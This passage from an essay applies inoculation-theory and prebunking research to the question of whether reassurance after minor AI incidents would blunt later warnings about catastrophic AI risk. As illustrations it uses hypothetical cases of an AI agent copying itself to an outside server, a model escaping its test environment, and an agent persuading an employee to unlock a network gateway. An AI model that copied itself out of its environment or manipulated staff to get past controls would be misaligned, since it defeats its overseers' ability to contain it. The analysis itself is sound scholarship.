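However, the answer has to address the worry that the attack raised. Students who read a refutation of other arguments after the attack averaged 9.62, slightly lower than those who read no defence. If people are worried because a model escaped from its test environment, a company may not reassure them much by explaining that no customer data leaked.

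Repairing a belief is also different from making it resistant. McGuire did not attack any of the repaired beliefs a second time, so the experiment cannot show whether the students would have resisted another argument. The immunization hypothesis requires that resistance, and people might regain their original confidence after an incident yet still be as easy to persuade as they were before it.

McGuire's attack and defence messages were only minutes apart, and he thought longer gaps might reveal effects of message order that his experiment had missed. But people tend to give more weight to what they heard last, and this tendency grows with the gap between messages. With several days in between, a late defence could seem more effective just because it was more recent. He recommended adding control groups to separate the two effects.

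### Controversial beliefs and other kinds of attack

McGuire made different predictions for controversial beliefs. He expected people who know that others dispute their belief to be more motivated to use supportive arguments, so a supportive defence would protect them better than it protected believers in truisms. They might also avoid refutational defences, which would remind them of strong objections. If so, a company that gave only reasons for confidence could make a disputed belief about AI more resistant than the experiments on truisms suggest, and a detailed reply to the critics might put off some of the people whose confidence it was meant to protect.

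Even the truisms may have been less sheltered than McGuire supposed. In a pilot study, Foster gave students five minutes to write arguments against a set of statements. The students wrote about as many against McGuire's truisms and similar beliefs as against less widely accepted statements. People can apparently think of objections to a truism when asked, even if they may seldom hear anyone attack one.

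Truisms can also lose that status over time. When Fransen and colleagues tested McGuire's original beliefs on students before their replication, none reached the required average of 13 out of 15. How much people care about a belief may also matter. Isaacs and Atkins, in *Effect of Using Truisms of Different Involvement Levels* (1972), confirmed McGuire's predictions for a truism with low personal involvement but not for one with high involvement.

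McGuire's students had to read attacks that sounded authoritative and contained factual arguments. He also thought it would be risky to assume the same results when people choose what to read, or when the attack comes from friends or from an authority who is present in person. Many people will hear about AI risk in these ways, from a worried colleague or a podcast they have chosen to play.

### A later argument about AI

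People who follow a minor AI incident will usually hear a different argument later. Suppose a model escapes from its test environment through a software flaw, and the company explains why its fix would also stop a more capable model. If a critic later warns that a more capable model could escape through a similar flaw, people who remember the explanation already have an answer. This resembles the condition in which McGuire found an R of 0.89.

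A researcher who warns of catastrophe might instead argue that a very capable model would behave well in every test and wait until people depended on it. The company's explanation about the software flaw does not answer this argument. The explanation would give no protection against it if McGuire's single-session result applied, but the experiment with Papageorgis suggests that it might prevent about two-fifths of the argument's effect. Both results come from experiments on health beliefs that almost nobody disputed, so they are at best rough guides to what would happen with AI.

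How new an argument seems also depends on how general the earlier refutation was. McGuire's refutations addressed particular claims, such as that check-ups cause hypochondria. People who have seen several AI incidents end harmlessly may draw a much broader conclusion, for instance that engineers always find the problem in time. They could use this against almost any argument about catastrophic risk, including one they have never heard. None of these experiments tested a refutation that broad.

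A real incident is also harder to refute than an essay. McGuire wrote in a later paper that a weakened attack should stimulate a person's defences without overcoming them. He could ensure this because he wrote both the objections and the replies, and chose facts that suited his purpose. When a model has escaped, the company has to admit it and can dispute only what the escape means for future models. People also know that the company wants to reassure them, whereas McGuire's students thought they were taking a test of analytical thinking.

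McGuire could also make sure that students read the refutations they were assigned by setting aside five minutes for reading. Nobody can do this with the public, and many people will see a headline about an AI incident but never read the company's reply. They will be as undefended as the students who read only McGuire's attack.

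## Threat, counterarguing and the effect of reassurance

McGuire thought resistance developed in three steps. A weakened attack creates threat, the sense that one's belief is vulnerable. Threat motivates people to defend the belief. They then rehearse counterarguments they have read, or think of new ones, to use against a stronger attack.

A refutational defence contributes to more than one of these steps. Compton (2021), in *Threat and/in Inoculation Theory*, explains that the objection creates threat, while the reply shows people how to argue back. Threat may also make the issue seem more important to people, and it leads them to talk about it. A 2015 study found that people who felt more threat talked about the issue more often and with more people. It found no evidence that they wanted reassurance, although researchers had at first supposed that people talked partly to seek reassurance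 about a belief they had begun to doubt.

In 1964 McGuire wrote that an effective defence "presumably should be threatening rather than reassuring about the belief". This poses a difficulty for the immunization hypothesis, whose second component is reassurance. If a company convinces people that AI is under control and the matter is closed, they have little reason to prepare for someone who says otherwise.

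The difficulty is smaller than it appears, because McGuire's refutations were reassuring too. Students read that check-ups cause hypochondria, then read why they do not. The threat came from the objection, and the reply did not erase it. For a minor AI incident to inoculate people, they must come away from the incident and the reassurance still believing that AI is under control, but expecting someone to dispute it.

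A forewarning creates that expectation more directly. Compton and Ivanov, in *Untangling Threat during Inoculation-Conferred Resistance to Influence*, found that forewarnings and refuted objections both generate threat, and that when a message contains both, the forewarning may generate most of it. An AI company has little reason to warn its customers that critics have strong arguments. A commentator who dislikes those critics might well give a forewarning, for example by writing that "the doomsayers will use this incident to scare you", and so could do more than the company to make people resist the critics' later warnings.

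### How researchers measure threat

Psychologists called threat essential to inoculation for decades, but they only began to measure it consistently in the late 1980s. On the usual scale, which dates from 1978, people rate how they feel about the prospect of an attack on their view. In *Countering accusations with inoculation*, Einwiller and Johar (2013) asked consumers to imagine receiving information that cast doubt on their opinion of a company. The consumers rated this possibility on seven-point scales, such as threatening to nonthreatening and dangerous to not dangerous.

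A scale like this mostly records apprehension. John Banas and Adam Richards argued in 2017 that the theory instead requires motivation to defend one's belief. They compared the old scale with a new measure of motivation in an experiment on propaganda for conspiracy theories about September 11. The inoculation messages had a clearer effect on motivation than on apprehension, and motivation better predicted who would resist the propaganda. Motivation was also less closely related to fear.

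Amazeen, Krishna and Su (2026) found the opposite in a larger study, *Apprehensive or Motivational Threat?*, which tested warnings about COVID-19 and genetically modified food on a representative sample of 1,150 American adults. Some warnings explained misleading techniques, while others mainly gave facts. With both kinds, apprehension was crucial to resisting false claims and motivation had no influence. The two studies used different subjects and messages, so it is hard to say which result would apply to AI.

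It is also unclear whether more threat produces more resistance. A 2010 meta-analysis found no sign that it does. Compton suggests that people need a certain amount of threat to start defending their belief, but that any more adds no resistance. However, Einwiller and Johar point out that the meta-analysis had little statistical power to detect a relationship. Researchers have also never managed to produce more than moderate threat. When one team described the coming attack as more serious and more certain, people felt no more threatened than after an ordinary forewarning. News that an AI system has escaped from its developers might be much more frightening than any of these messages, and the experiments give little idea of how it would affect resistance.

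Threat alone is not enough to make people resist persuasion. *Inoculating Resolve* (2022) describes messages designed to protect people's commitment to their New Year resolutions. The messages raised scores on the usual measure of threat, but people who read them were no better at maintaining their attitude, their confidence or their intention to keep the resolution than people who read nothing. Likewise, a person could learn from an AI incident that their belief that "AI is under control" is open to doubt without becoming better able to defend that belief.

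The usual scale would be especially hard to interpret in a study of AI. Someone who believes that AI is under control may find contrary information frightening simply because, if true, it would mean that AI is dangerous. Their answer would then reflect fear of AI, whether or not they wanted to defend their belief. McGuire's truism about brushing teeth carried little risk of this confusion. A study of the immunization hypothesis would do better to ask separately how afraid people are of AI and how much they want to defend their view of it.

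### Anger, happiness and fear

The best evidence that a reassuring message can create resistance comes from a 2001 experiment by the communication researcher Michael Pfau and colleagues. They wrote some inoculation messages meant to make people angry, some meant to make them happy, and some that relied on reasoning. The angry messages blamed the other side for blocking what people wanted. The happy ones said that keeping their existing belief would lead to good things. Pfau's team expected anger to make people examine arguments more carefully and happiness to make them avoid the effort.

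The happy messages produced the most resistance, even though they created less threat than the angry ones. Compton, Ivanov and Hester (2022), in *Inoculation Theory and Affect*, report that Pfau's team had no obvious explanation and wondered whether the happy messages were simply more reassuring. As Pfau had predicted, the anger people felt seemed to strengthen their resistance and the happiness they felt seemed to weaken it, so the happy messages probably worked for some reason other than happiness.

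Pfau's analysis also found that inoculation messages increased resistance in a way that neither threat nor counterarguing explained, and several later studies have found the same. With the happy messages, resistance did not seem to depend on threat or counterarguing. If people can become resistant in some other way, McGuire's requirement is less of an obstacle to the immunization hypothesis. But nobody has identified how this happens, so it is hard to predict which reassurances about AI would work that way. Pfau tested new messages in 2009, and again every kind of inoculation message produced resistance. But the messages meant to make people happy did not make them happier than the other messages did, so the study could not show how happiness affects resistance.

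With AI, it probably matters whom people are angry at. In a 2013 experiment, Miller and colleagues used inoculation messages with added language that provoked reactance, the urge to reject a message that seems to restrict one's freedom. The added language made people angrier at the source of the later attack and more resistant to the attack. A commentator who says that alarmists want to take away useful tools might have the same effect. But an AI incident could just as easily make people angry at the company that caused it, which would hardly help them defend the belief that AI is under control.

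A calm answer to an upsetting incident may also fail because it is much less emotional than the incident. In a 2003 experiment on animal testing, Robin Nabi used videos in which the objections and the replies had either strong or weak emotional images. People resisted the attack best when both were equally emotional, and resistance was weaker or absent when one was much more emotional than the other. A technical explanation of access permissions could fail for this reason if it follows vivid news reports about an AI system that deceived its operators.

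### Two statements about one incident

Suppose that a company's AI agent, while reorganizing some files, copies itself to a rented server outside the company. A technician notices within the hour and deletes the copy. The company could publish a bare reassurance:

> On Tuesday one of our agents copied itself to an outside server. We deleted the copy within an hour and fixed the fault. Our systems are secure, and the public was never in danger.

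It could also publish a refuting reassurance:

> On Tuesday one of our agents copied itself to an outside server. We deleted the copy within an hour. Some people fear that a more capable agent would hide its copy where nobody could find it. But an agent can leave our network only through one gateway, which we had left open by mistake. A person must now unlock that gateway with a physical key, which no agent can do, however capable.

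The first statement may restore people's belief that AI is under control, but it doesn't prepare them for arguments against that belief. If a researcher later warns that a more capable agent would hide its copies, people will have no answer ready. The theory predicts that this warning will lower their belief about as much as if they had never heard of the incident.

People who read the second statement know what critics fear and have a reply, so they should lose less confidence when the researcher makes the same argument. The reply can have this effect even if it is wrong. A more capable agent might talk an employee into unlocking the gateway, but a reader who hasn't thought of this would still feel able to answer the researcher.

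Before the researcher speaks, people who read only the reassurance might be the more confident group, because nobody has mentioned hidden copies to them. McGuire's students were likewise more confident after a supportive defence.

The difference between the statements may be smaller in practice. The company mentions in the bare reassurance that it deleted the copy within an hour, and some readers will conclude that engineers catch such problems quickly. These readers supply the refutation that the company left out. McGuire's students found it difficult to come up with refutations themselves, so many readers may not do it.

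Both statements would affect someone who already believes AI is dangerous differently. Compton observes that the threatening parts of a message reassure people who hold the opposite view, while the reassuring parts threaten them. This reader would see the escape as confirmation and the story about the physical key as an attack on their belief. They might look for a flaw in the story and become harder to reassure the next time. But inoculation messages can also win over people who disagree. *The Role of Threat and Counterarguing in Therapeutic Inoculation*, by Ivanov, Rains and colleagues, revisits an experiment in which such messages changed the attitudes of people who had started out neutral or opposed, and then protected the new attitudes.

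### Companies that inoculate the public about themselves

Public relations researchers have studied whether a company can inoculate people against criticism of itself. In 1995 Michael Burgoon, Michael Pfau and Thomas Birk examined advertisements in which a company argues for its side of a public issue. They proposed that such advertising mainly serves to keep people who already agree with the company from changing their minds, and to make the company more credible to them. They thought it was a poor way to convert opponents.

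Wan and Pfau (2004) applied the idea to messages companies issue before a crisis. Einwiller and Johar report that these messages helped among people who already had a good opinion of the company but had no effect on people who were neutral or hostile. Inoculation and supportive messages both protected existing good opinions of the company. Wan and Pfau thought supportive messages might be the better choice if no crisis followed, because inoculation messages expose people to criticism they might otherwise never have heard.

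Of these studies, Einwiller and Johar's own experiment comes closest to testing bare reassurance against refuting reassurance. They used a real electronics retailer, renamed Media Discount, that consumer advocates had accused of advertising bargains without stocking enough of them. In the supportive advertisement, the retailer said it wanted "happy bargain hunters" and studied demand carefully to stay well stocked. The refutational advertisement was the same, except that it began by acknowledging the criticism. A third group saw no advertisement for the retailer. Ten days later, everyone read a newspaper article containing the accusation.

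The researchers compared the quarter of participants who identified most with the retailer with the quarter who identified least, 136 people after exclusions. They measured attitude and belief in the accusation on seven-point scales.

| Identification with the retailer | Advertisement | Change in attitude | Belief in the accusation | Counterarguments listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | −0.96 | 4.83 | 0.50 |
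| Low | Supportive | −0.70 | 4.43 | 0.50 |
| Low | Refutational | −0.23 | 4.15 | 1.45 |
| High | None | −0.25 | 3.19 | 0.90 |
| High | Supportive | −0.39 | 2.50 | 0.95 |
| High | Refutational | −0.52 | 2.44 | 1.63 |

Among people who did not identify with the retailer, the refutational advertisement prevented about three-quarters of the fall in attitude. Those who saw it also produced more counterarguments and were less inclined to pass the accusation on. The supportive advertisement had a much smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. People who identified with the retailer hardly changed their attitude whatever they saw, and both advertisements made them less likely to believe the accusation.

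The benefit to attitudes therefore appeared among the people who felt least threatened. Einwiller and Johar suggest that these participants read the refutational advertisement closely because they enjoyed seeing a company they disliked acknowledge criticism, and so also took in its answer. If so, an AI company that openly repeats its critics' worries might get the attention of people who would ignore plain praise of its safety record.

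Each group had only 20 to 27 people, and the refutational advertisement was not significantly better than the supportive one at protecting attitudes. The researchers measured attitudes before the advertisement and after the accusation, but not in between, so the refutational advertisement may have improved people's opinion of the retailer, and the accusation may then have lowered it as much as in the other groups. The advertisement had also answered the same accusation that people later saw, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have resisted a different one.

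Other studies disagree about how much mentioning the criticism helps. Wigley, in *Relative effectiveness of bolstering and inoculation approaches in crisis communication*, used a real company crisis. Inoculation protected the company's reputation, but messages that stressed its good points or its social responsibility worked equally well. None of them protected people's general attitude to the company. Wigley also found no harm from inoculation when no crisis followed, contrary to Wan and Pfau's concern.

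In *Corporate advertising as inoculation against negative news* (2002), people who initially liked an organization saw a negative news report about it, and some also saw an advertisement that only promoted its image. Those who saw the advertisement ended up with a worse opinion of the organization than those who saw only the report, perhaps because the contrast made it look insincere. An AI company that advertises how safe its models are could run the same risk when one of them misbehaves.

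A detailed reply seems to work better than a simple denial. Lu (2022) showed 490 American adults false information about an organization in a crisis, with a correction either before or after it. Some corrections only rebutted the claim, while others explained the facts. Corrections helped the organization's reputation most when they came first, especially if they explained the facts. The statement about the physical key is detailed, but a company would have to publish something like it before people encountered the researcher's argument.

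The study closest in subject to AI is about government security agencies and terrorism. *Using an inoculation message approach to promote public confidence in protective agencies* (2016) reports a four-phase experiment with 355 members of a consumer panel. Inoculation messages made people more confident that the agencies could prevent politically motivated violence and limit its effects. But according to Communication Currents, a magazine about communication research, the messages did not make people less afraid of flying just after news of an attack on an airliner.

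The messages also did not convince people that earlier attacks had failed because security officers were skilful. This matters for the immunization hypothesis, under which people would look back on several contained AI incidents and credit the engineers. If they attribute the outcomes to luck, they have no reason to think that engineers would contain the next incident, and a long list of narrow escapes might worry them more.

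### Companies that disclose their own bad news

Most of these studies test ways to protect companies against false or unfair accusations. The retailer in Einwiller and Johar's study had won a lawsuit over the claim about its stock, and they consider inoculation workable only when the accusation is invalid. An AI incident is different because the system did misbehave. For true accusations, crisis researchers more often recommend "stealing thunder", in which an organization announces its own mistake before anyone else does. Experiments have found that this makes the organization seem more credible and the crisis less severe. In *“Truth Sandwich” To Dispel Crisis Misinformation*, Kim and Lim reported an experiment with 483 social media users in which stealing thunder improved an organization's reputation and made people more willing to support it.

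An AI company could combine the two methods by first disclosing that its agent had copied itself and then answering the argument that a more capable agent would copy itself and hide.

Disclosure might also weaken the warning without leading people to counterargue. If it makes an incident seem less severe, people may not see the incident as an attack on their belief that AI is under control. They would then feel little threat, and McGuire's theory gives no reason to expect them to resist a stronger argument later. The chatbot study by Weiler and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. Its warning kept users from leaving after a failure, possibly because they had expected one. Expecting a failure would not necessarily make them harder to persuade that chatbots are dangerous.

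Trust in the source could also explain some of these results. People who like a company have a reason to accept its reply, while people who distrust it may read the same words as an excuse. An unexpected source may sometimes be more persuasive. *Psychological inoculation against vaccine misinformation*, a dissertation, compared messages from people's own political side with messages from the other side, and found that the other side's messages appeared to be more persuasive among people with extremely strong political loyalties. A well-known critic of AI companies who called an incident harmless might similarly reassure people whom the company could not.

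Trust gained through disclosure could make people resist a catastrophic-risk argument because the company says it is wrong, even if they have no counterarguments of their own. This resistance would depend on the company's reputation for honesty, and people could lose it as soon as they learned that the company had concealed an incident. People who had worked out why they thought AI was under control would still have those reasons for resisting the argument.

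## How far resistance spreads and how long it lasts

People can use an answer to a worry about AI only while they remember it, and only against arguments it fits. A catastrophic-risk argument may come long after the incident a company explained away and may raise a different worry. Since McGuire's first experiments, researchers have tested inoculation against new arguments, on disputed subjects and over longer periods.

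### New arguments against the same belief

John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation in a 2010 meta-analysis. They reported effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. After an attack on a belief, inoculated people held it more strongly than people with no defence (*d* = 0.43) and than people who had read a supportive message (*d* = 0.22). If scores follow a bell curve, the average inoculated person held the belief more strongly than about 67% of people with no defence and about 59% of those who had read a supportive message.

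The two figures come from partly different experiments, but they suggest that supportive messages give perhaps half as much protection as refutations. A company that gives good reasons for confidence in AI, without mentioning critics, might make people somewhat more resistant. Reassurance without reasons would probably do less.

Banas and Rains found no significant difference in resistance between attacks that repeated the refuted arguments and attacks that used new ones. This supports the immunization hypothesis much more than McGuire's single-session experiment did, in which a refutation gave almost no protection against new arguments. Later researchers usually waited longer before the attack and often chose disputed subjects, so their participants had more time and material to build a defence. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that protection was equal. The new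 arguments were also usually further objections on the same subject, whereas an argument about a superintelligent system may have little in common with a company's account of a software fault.

Resistance can sometimes spread to a different belief. In a 2012 experiment by Kimberly Parker and colleagues with 120 young adults, messages that defended attitudes to safe sex also gave some protection to attitudes about binge drinking, which the messages had not mentioned. The sample was small, and both subjects concern risks that young people take on a night out.

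### Teaching people to recognize techniques

Many researchers now aim for broad protection from the start. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, distinguishes two kinds of inoculation. The issue-based kind answers a particular false claim, while the technique-based kind teaches people to recognize a misleading technique that many false claims use, such as a logical fallacy or an appeal to emotion.

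A commentator who wanted to protect the belief that AI is under control could explain why a model cannot hide copies of itself, which would answer one argument. The commentator could instead tell people to distrust anyone who argues from frightening scenarios, and people could then apply that advice to arguments the commentator had never heard.

Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) ran the main field test of the second approach, reported in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. They made five videos of about 90 seconds each, on emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (which present two options as the only ones), scapegoating and personal attacks. Each video warned viewers that someone might try to mislead them, explained the technique and gave harmless, funny examples.

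In the first five experiments, Americans watched one of these videos or one about freezer burn, then rated invented social media posts on other subjects. The inoculation videos made people better at recognizing the techniques, with effect sizes between 0.28 and 0.68. They helped less with telling trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones (0.10 to 0.32) and with deciding what to share (0.10 to 0.22).

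Roozenbeek and colleagues then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where nearly a million people watched for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of them a single headline, such as one claiming that we must either improve education or deal with street crime, and asked which technique it used. About 11,400 viewers answered, as did 11,200 similar users who had not seen a video. The viewers did about 5% better. The effect was 0.09 on a scale for comparing proportions, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. Viewers were asked only about the technique in their own video, so the study could not show whether they also got better at recognizing other techniques.

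A larger campaign had an even smaller measured effect. Google and its partners showed videos about three tactics to more than 120 million YouTube users before the 2024 European elections. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* (Biddlestone, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an average improvement of 1.53% in YouTube's own surveys. The researchers later tested the videos on almost 20,000 people aged 45 and over and found effects between about 0.08 and 0.38.

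Resistance did spread to some extent in these tests. A 50-second video about scapegoating also helped people spot posts that left out essential context or attacked an opponent's character. But it led them to see manipulation in posts that used none, so the apparent spread may partly reflect a general readiness to suspect it.

### Using the lesson without a prompt

In most of these studies, a researcher asks people to look for manipulation, but nobody asks them to when they read an argument about AI in a newspaper or hear one from a friend. Experiments with simulated social media feeds are closer to ordinary life, and their results conflict.

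In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) had 2,430 people in Britain browse a mock feed of 30 posts, half of them real examples of misinformation. Some participants first took a short training session that warned them about misinformation and explained how to judge a post's reliability. Their odds of liking a false post were 59% lower than untrained people's. Facebook-style labels that marked posts as false reduced the odds by only 33%. The training worked much better against some posts than others, and its effect varied more among posts about politics and finance than among posts about health.

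Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. In five experiments, teaching people about emotional manipulation reduced their engagement with emotional posts only when the whole feed consisted of invented posts designed for the task. The effect seemed to disappear when the researchers added real tweets, or invented ones that used other techniques such as personal attacks.

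A field experiment on Twitter tested whether people change their behaviour, but it largely failed for technical reasons. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, aimed video advertisements at 967,640 users and found no meaningful change in what they posted or shared. However, Twitter blurred the targeting to protect privacy, and only about 7.5% of these users could have seen a video. The researchers therefore think they probably missed any real effect. They could also get significant results in opposite directions, depending on which periods before and after the advertisements they compared.

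### People who already disagree

Therapeutic inoculation, for people who are undecided or already disagree, has to change a belief before it can protect the new one.

In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues asked more than 2,000 Americans what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. When the researchers told people that 97% agree, their estimates rose by about 20 percentage points. If people then saw a petition claiming that more than 31,000 scientists disagree, the gain shrank to about half a point.

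Some participants read a defence between the two messages. A brief warning that politically motivated groups try to mislead the public preserved a gain of about 6.5 points. A longer message that also explained what was wrong with the petition, including that some of its signatures were fake, preserved about 13 points. With gains in place of final beliefs, the formula for resistance gives

R ≈ (13 − 0.5) / (20 − 0.5) ≈ 0.64

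The longer message therefore prevented almost two-thirds of the petition's effect on a belief many participants had formed only minutes earlier. Republicans, Democrats and independents all moved in the same direction.

John Cook and colleagues tested a technique-based defence in the same year. They told people how the tobacco industry had used fake experts to create doubt about the dangers of smoking, then showed them misinformation based on the climate petition. Among people who had read no defence, the misinformation affected strong supporters of free markets most, which widened an existing political divide. The tobacco lesson largely prevented this, even though it didn't cover climate change.

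Both experiments protected an accurate belief about what scientists think. Most people have little personal stake in that belief, and it may be easier to change than their view of whether AI companies can control their products. In *Persistence of Misinformation*, Zhou and Shen (2025) argue that false beliefs survive correction partly because people are biased in how they process information that contradicts their beliefs, and they propose inoculation as a remedy. But the same bias could lead people who think AI is dangerous to reject a company's reassurance, so that it wouldn't make them more resistant to later warnings.

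### Forgetting and booster messages

Banas and Rains found that resistance was about as strong after a moderate delay as immediately after the treatment, but weaker after more than two weeks. Few researchers had followed people for longer until Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 11,759 participants, reported in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*.

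One treatment was a text about the scientific consensus on climate change, which people read before seeing a misleading petition. Another was *Bad News*, an online game in which players learn six common techniques by spreading misinformation themselves. The third was a short video about emotional language. Some people also received a booster, a second treatment about nine days after the first. The table gives the effects in *d*, compared with people who received no inoculation.

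| Treatment | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on emotional language | 0.30 | Not reported | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days and about a quarter of what remained over the next three weeks. Some of this decline may have been ordinary persuasion wearing off. Readers raised their estimate of scientific agreement from 85% to 92% even though they had also seen the petition, so the text must have taught them something as well as protecting what they already believed.

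The evidence on videos is mixed. The effect in the table was still significant after 29 days, but Maertens and colleagues also write that, without a booster, the effects of both the game and the video lost significance within two weeks. The paper on the Twitter experiment cites earlier research in which the effect of its video faded within 48 hours.

The effect lasted longer in people who remembered more of the treatment. Maertens and colleagues tested participants' memory of it with multiple-choice questions and asked how motivated they were to defend themselves against misinformation. Memory predicted resistance better than motivation did, and motivation seemed to matter mainly because motivated people remembered more.

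They also compared three booster videos. One repeated the original, one only reminded viewers of the threat, and one only explained again how to spot emotional manipulation. The last worked best and restored the full original effect. The threat reminder didn't make people more motivated or better at remembering the lesson. People who read the climate text twice did not do significantly better after 29 days than people who read it once, so it is uncertain how much a booster helps.

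These results conflict with McGuire's idea that protection first grows as people find new reasons for their belief. Maertens and colleagues think it fades from the beginning, and fastest at first. Their evidence doesn't quite rule out McGuire's idea, because he found growth over two days, and only against new arguments. In the climate experiment, the first delayed measurement came after eight days, and the text had already answered the petition.

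*Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. Young adults in Britain saw a 19-second Instagram advertisement that warned against fearmongering, with an invented headline linking yoga to a terrifying cancer. Up to ten days later, 60% of viewers and 38% of a comparison group identified emotional manipulation in another headline. Five months later, the figures were 66% and 44%, so the gap was still 22 percentage points.

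The video may not have caused the whole gap, because the experiment was not fully randomized. The researchers polled only viewers who had watched at least half of the video, and only about 1% of people answered. Someone who watches that much of an advertisement about manipulation may already be better at noticing it, and would still be better five months later. The second poll probably also reached different people, and each poll had only one question with two possible answers.

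There also seems to be a trade-off between how widely a lesson applies and how long people remember it. Maertens and colleagues suggest that the climate text's effect lasted longer than the game's because the text concerned a few specific facts, which are easier to remember and to recognize in an attack. Van der Linden and colleagues note that short lessons about one technique tend to last longer than lessons about several. The immunization hypothesis requires an answer broad enough to meet unfamiliar arguments about AI and simple enough to remember for months. The belief that engineers always find the problem in time might be both.

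### From one person to another

People who miss a company's account of an AI incident may still hear about it from someone who read it. Josh Compton and Michael Pfau proposed in 2009 that people could spread resistance by word of mouth. *Inoculation theory* (2024), a review of the field, cites several later studies of what people discuss after inoculation. In one, published in 2012, Bobi Ivanov and colleagues found that inoculated people talked about the subject more than others did, and that talking seemed to strengthen their own resistance.

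Much less is known about the people they talk to. A listener may hear only a conclusion, such as "that business with the escaped model turned out to be nothing", without the worry or the answer to it. A refuting reassurance would then become a bare one. Van der Linden and colleagues leave the question of whether viewers share prebunking videos to future research.

Biddlestone and colleagues asked people how likely they were to share the videos, and those who said they were more likely to do so generally learned more from them. This suggests that the people who pass on a lesson may be the ones who understood it, though they may have paid more attention because they liked the video. But the long video about scapegoating improved decisions about which posts to share only among people who were less likely to share the video itself.

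Inoculation could also protect untreated people by stopping an argument before it reaches them, which researchers compare to herd immunity. Suppose that everyone who accepts an argument goes on to persuade 1.25 others on average, and that inoculation halves a person's chance of accepting it. If a share *v* of the population has had the treatment, each convert persuades

1.25 × (1 − 0.5*v*)

others. This falls below 1 when *v* is more than 0.4, so the argument would die out if over 40% of people had been treated. If inoculation reduced the chance of acceptance by only a tenth, however, each convert would still persuade 1.125 others even after everyone had been treated, and the argument would go on spreading.

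The small effects in field studies make the second case more realistic. The comparison also fits AI poorly. People hear about catastrophic risk from newspapers, politicians and well-known scientists as well as from one another, so an argument can still reach them even if the people they know never repeat it.

### Months after an AI incident

Suppose a company answers the worry raised by a minor incident, and its answer at first halves the effect of a catastrophic-risk argument on a reader who believes AI is under control. If the argument would otherwise lower this belief by 20 points, the answer prevents 10 points of that drop. If the protection fades as the climate text's did, a month later it prevents about 4. It may prevent less if the argument is about a future system that could deceive its developers, because the climate experiment used an attack that people had already seen refuted.

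Any alarm from the incident may also fade, and the outcome depends on whether it fades faster than the resistance. The alarm might last longer, because a story about a model that escaped from its developers is easier to remember than an explanation of network permissions. After some months, a person may remember the story but have forgotten the explanation that answered it.

Further incidents could change this. If another model misbehaves and another company gives a similar explanation, the explanation acts as a booster by letting people rehearse the answer. The experiments suggest that it would have to repeat the reasons why the problem is under control. If a commentator only warned that alarmists were about to exploit the new incident, that would resemble the reminder about the threat, which did little in the video experiment. But each incident also gives people a new reason to doubt that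 AI is under control, and none of the booster experiments exposed people to a new real failure each time.

The public will also be divided when it hears the later argument. Some people will have accepted the reassurance and kept their belief that AI is under control. Others will still think AI is dangerous, and if campaigners have warned them that companies always call such failures isolated, they may be inoculated against reassurance. The average across both groups could change little even if each had become harder to persuade.

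Even without an AI incident, technique-based messages could affect how people respond to warnings about AI. The Instagram advertisement taught people to treat fearmongering as a sign of manipulation, and the argument that AI could kill everyone is frightening even when made calmly. Van der Linden and colleagues accept that a message can be emotional without being misleading, and cite climate change as a serious threat that people can describe with or without exaggeration. A viewer who remembers only that frightening headlines are suspect may not make that distinction for warnings about AI.

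## Whether prebunking improves judgement or raises general doubt

A lesson about fearmongering may teach people to recognize false alarms, or it may just make them suspicious of anything alarming. Either way, they will reject more false claims about AI. But people who have only become more suspicious will also reject accurate warnings more often. If they wrongly believe that AI is under control, they will take longer to learn that they are wrong.

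The measure of resistance from the opening section cannot distinguish better judgement from general doubt, because it only records how well a belief survives an argument, whether good or bad. Some early studies of prebunking had a similar gap, because researchers reported that people believed less false news after a lesson but did not report how the same people judged true news.

### Two ways to catch more false claims

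Psychologists can use signal detection theory to separate better judgement from greater suspicion. Tom Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces the theory to studies of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator had to decide whether a blip on the screen was a plane or static. Operators who reported more blips as planes would miss fewer planes but raise more false alarms, without being any better at telling planes from static.

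Suppose people label a series of news items true or false. Let H be the share of false items that they correctly call false, and F the share of true items that they wrongly call false. The theory combines these into one score for telling true from false and another for suspicion:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 0.50 lies in the middle, so z(0.50) = 0, while z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. People with a higher d′ are better at telling false items from true ones, and people with a d′ of 0 do no better than chance. People with a negative c lean towards calling items false.

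Suppose that before a lesson, people call 70% of the false items and 30% of the true items false:

d′ = 0.524 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.05

c = −½[0.524 + (−0.524)] = 0

After the lesson they call 80% of the false items false, which looks like progress. But they now also call 42% of the true items false:

d′ = 0.842 − (−0.202) ≈ 1.04

c = −½[0.842 + (−0.202)] = −0.32

They catch more false items only because they have become more suspicious. Their ability to tell true from false has hardly changed.

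How much harm this does depends on how much false news people see. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that most people see more true news than false. If 5 out of every 100 items are false, the people in this example would make about 30 mistakes per 100 items before the lesson, believing one or two false items and rejecting 28 or 29 true ones. After the lesson they would make about 41, believing one false item and rejecting about 40 true ones.

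### A second look at the prebunking games

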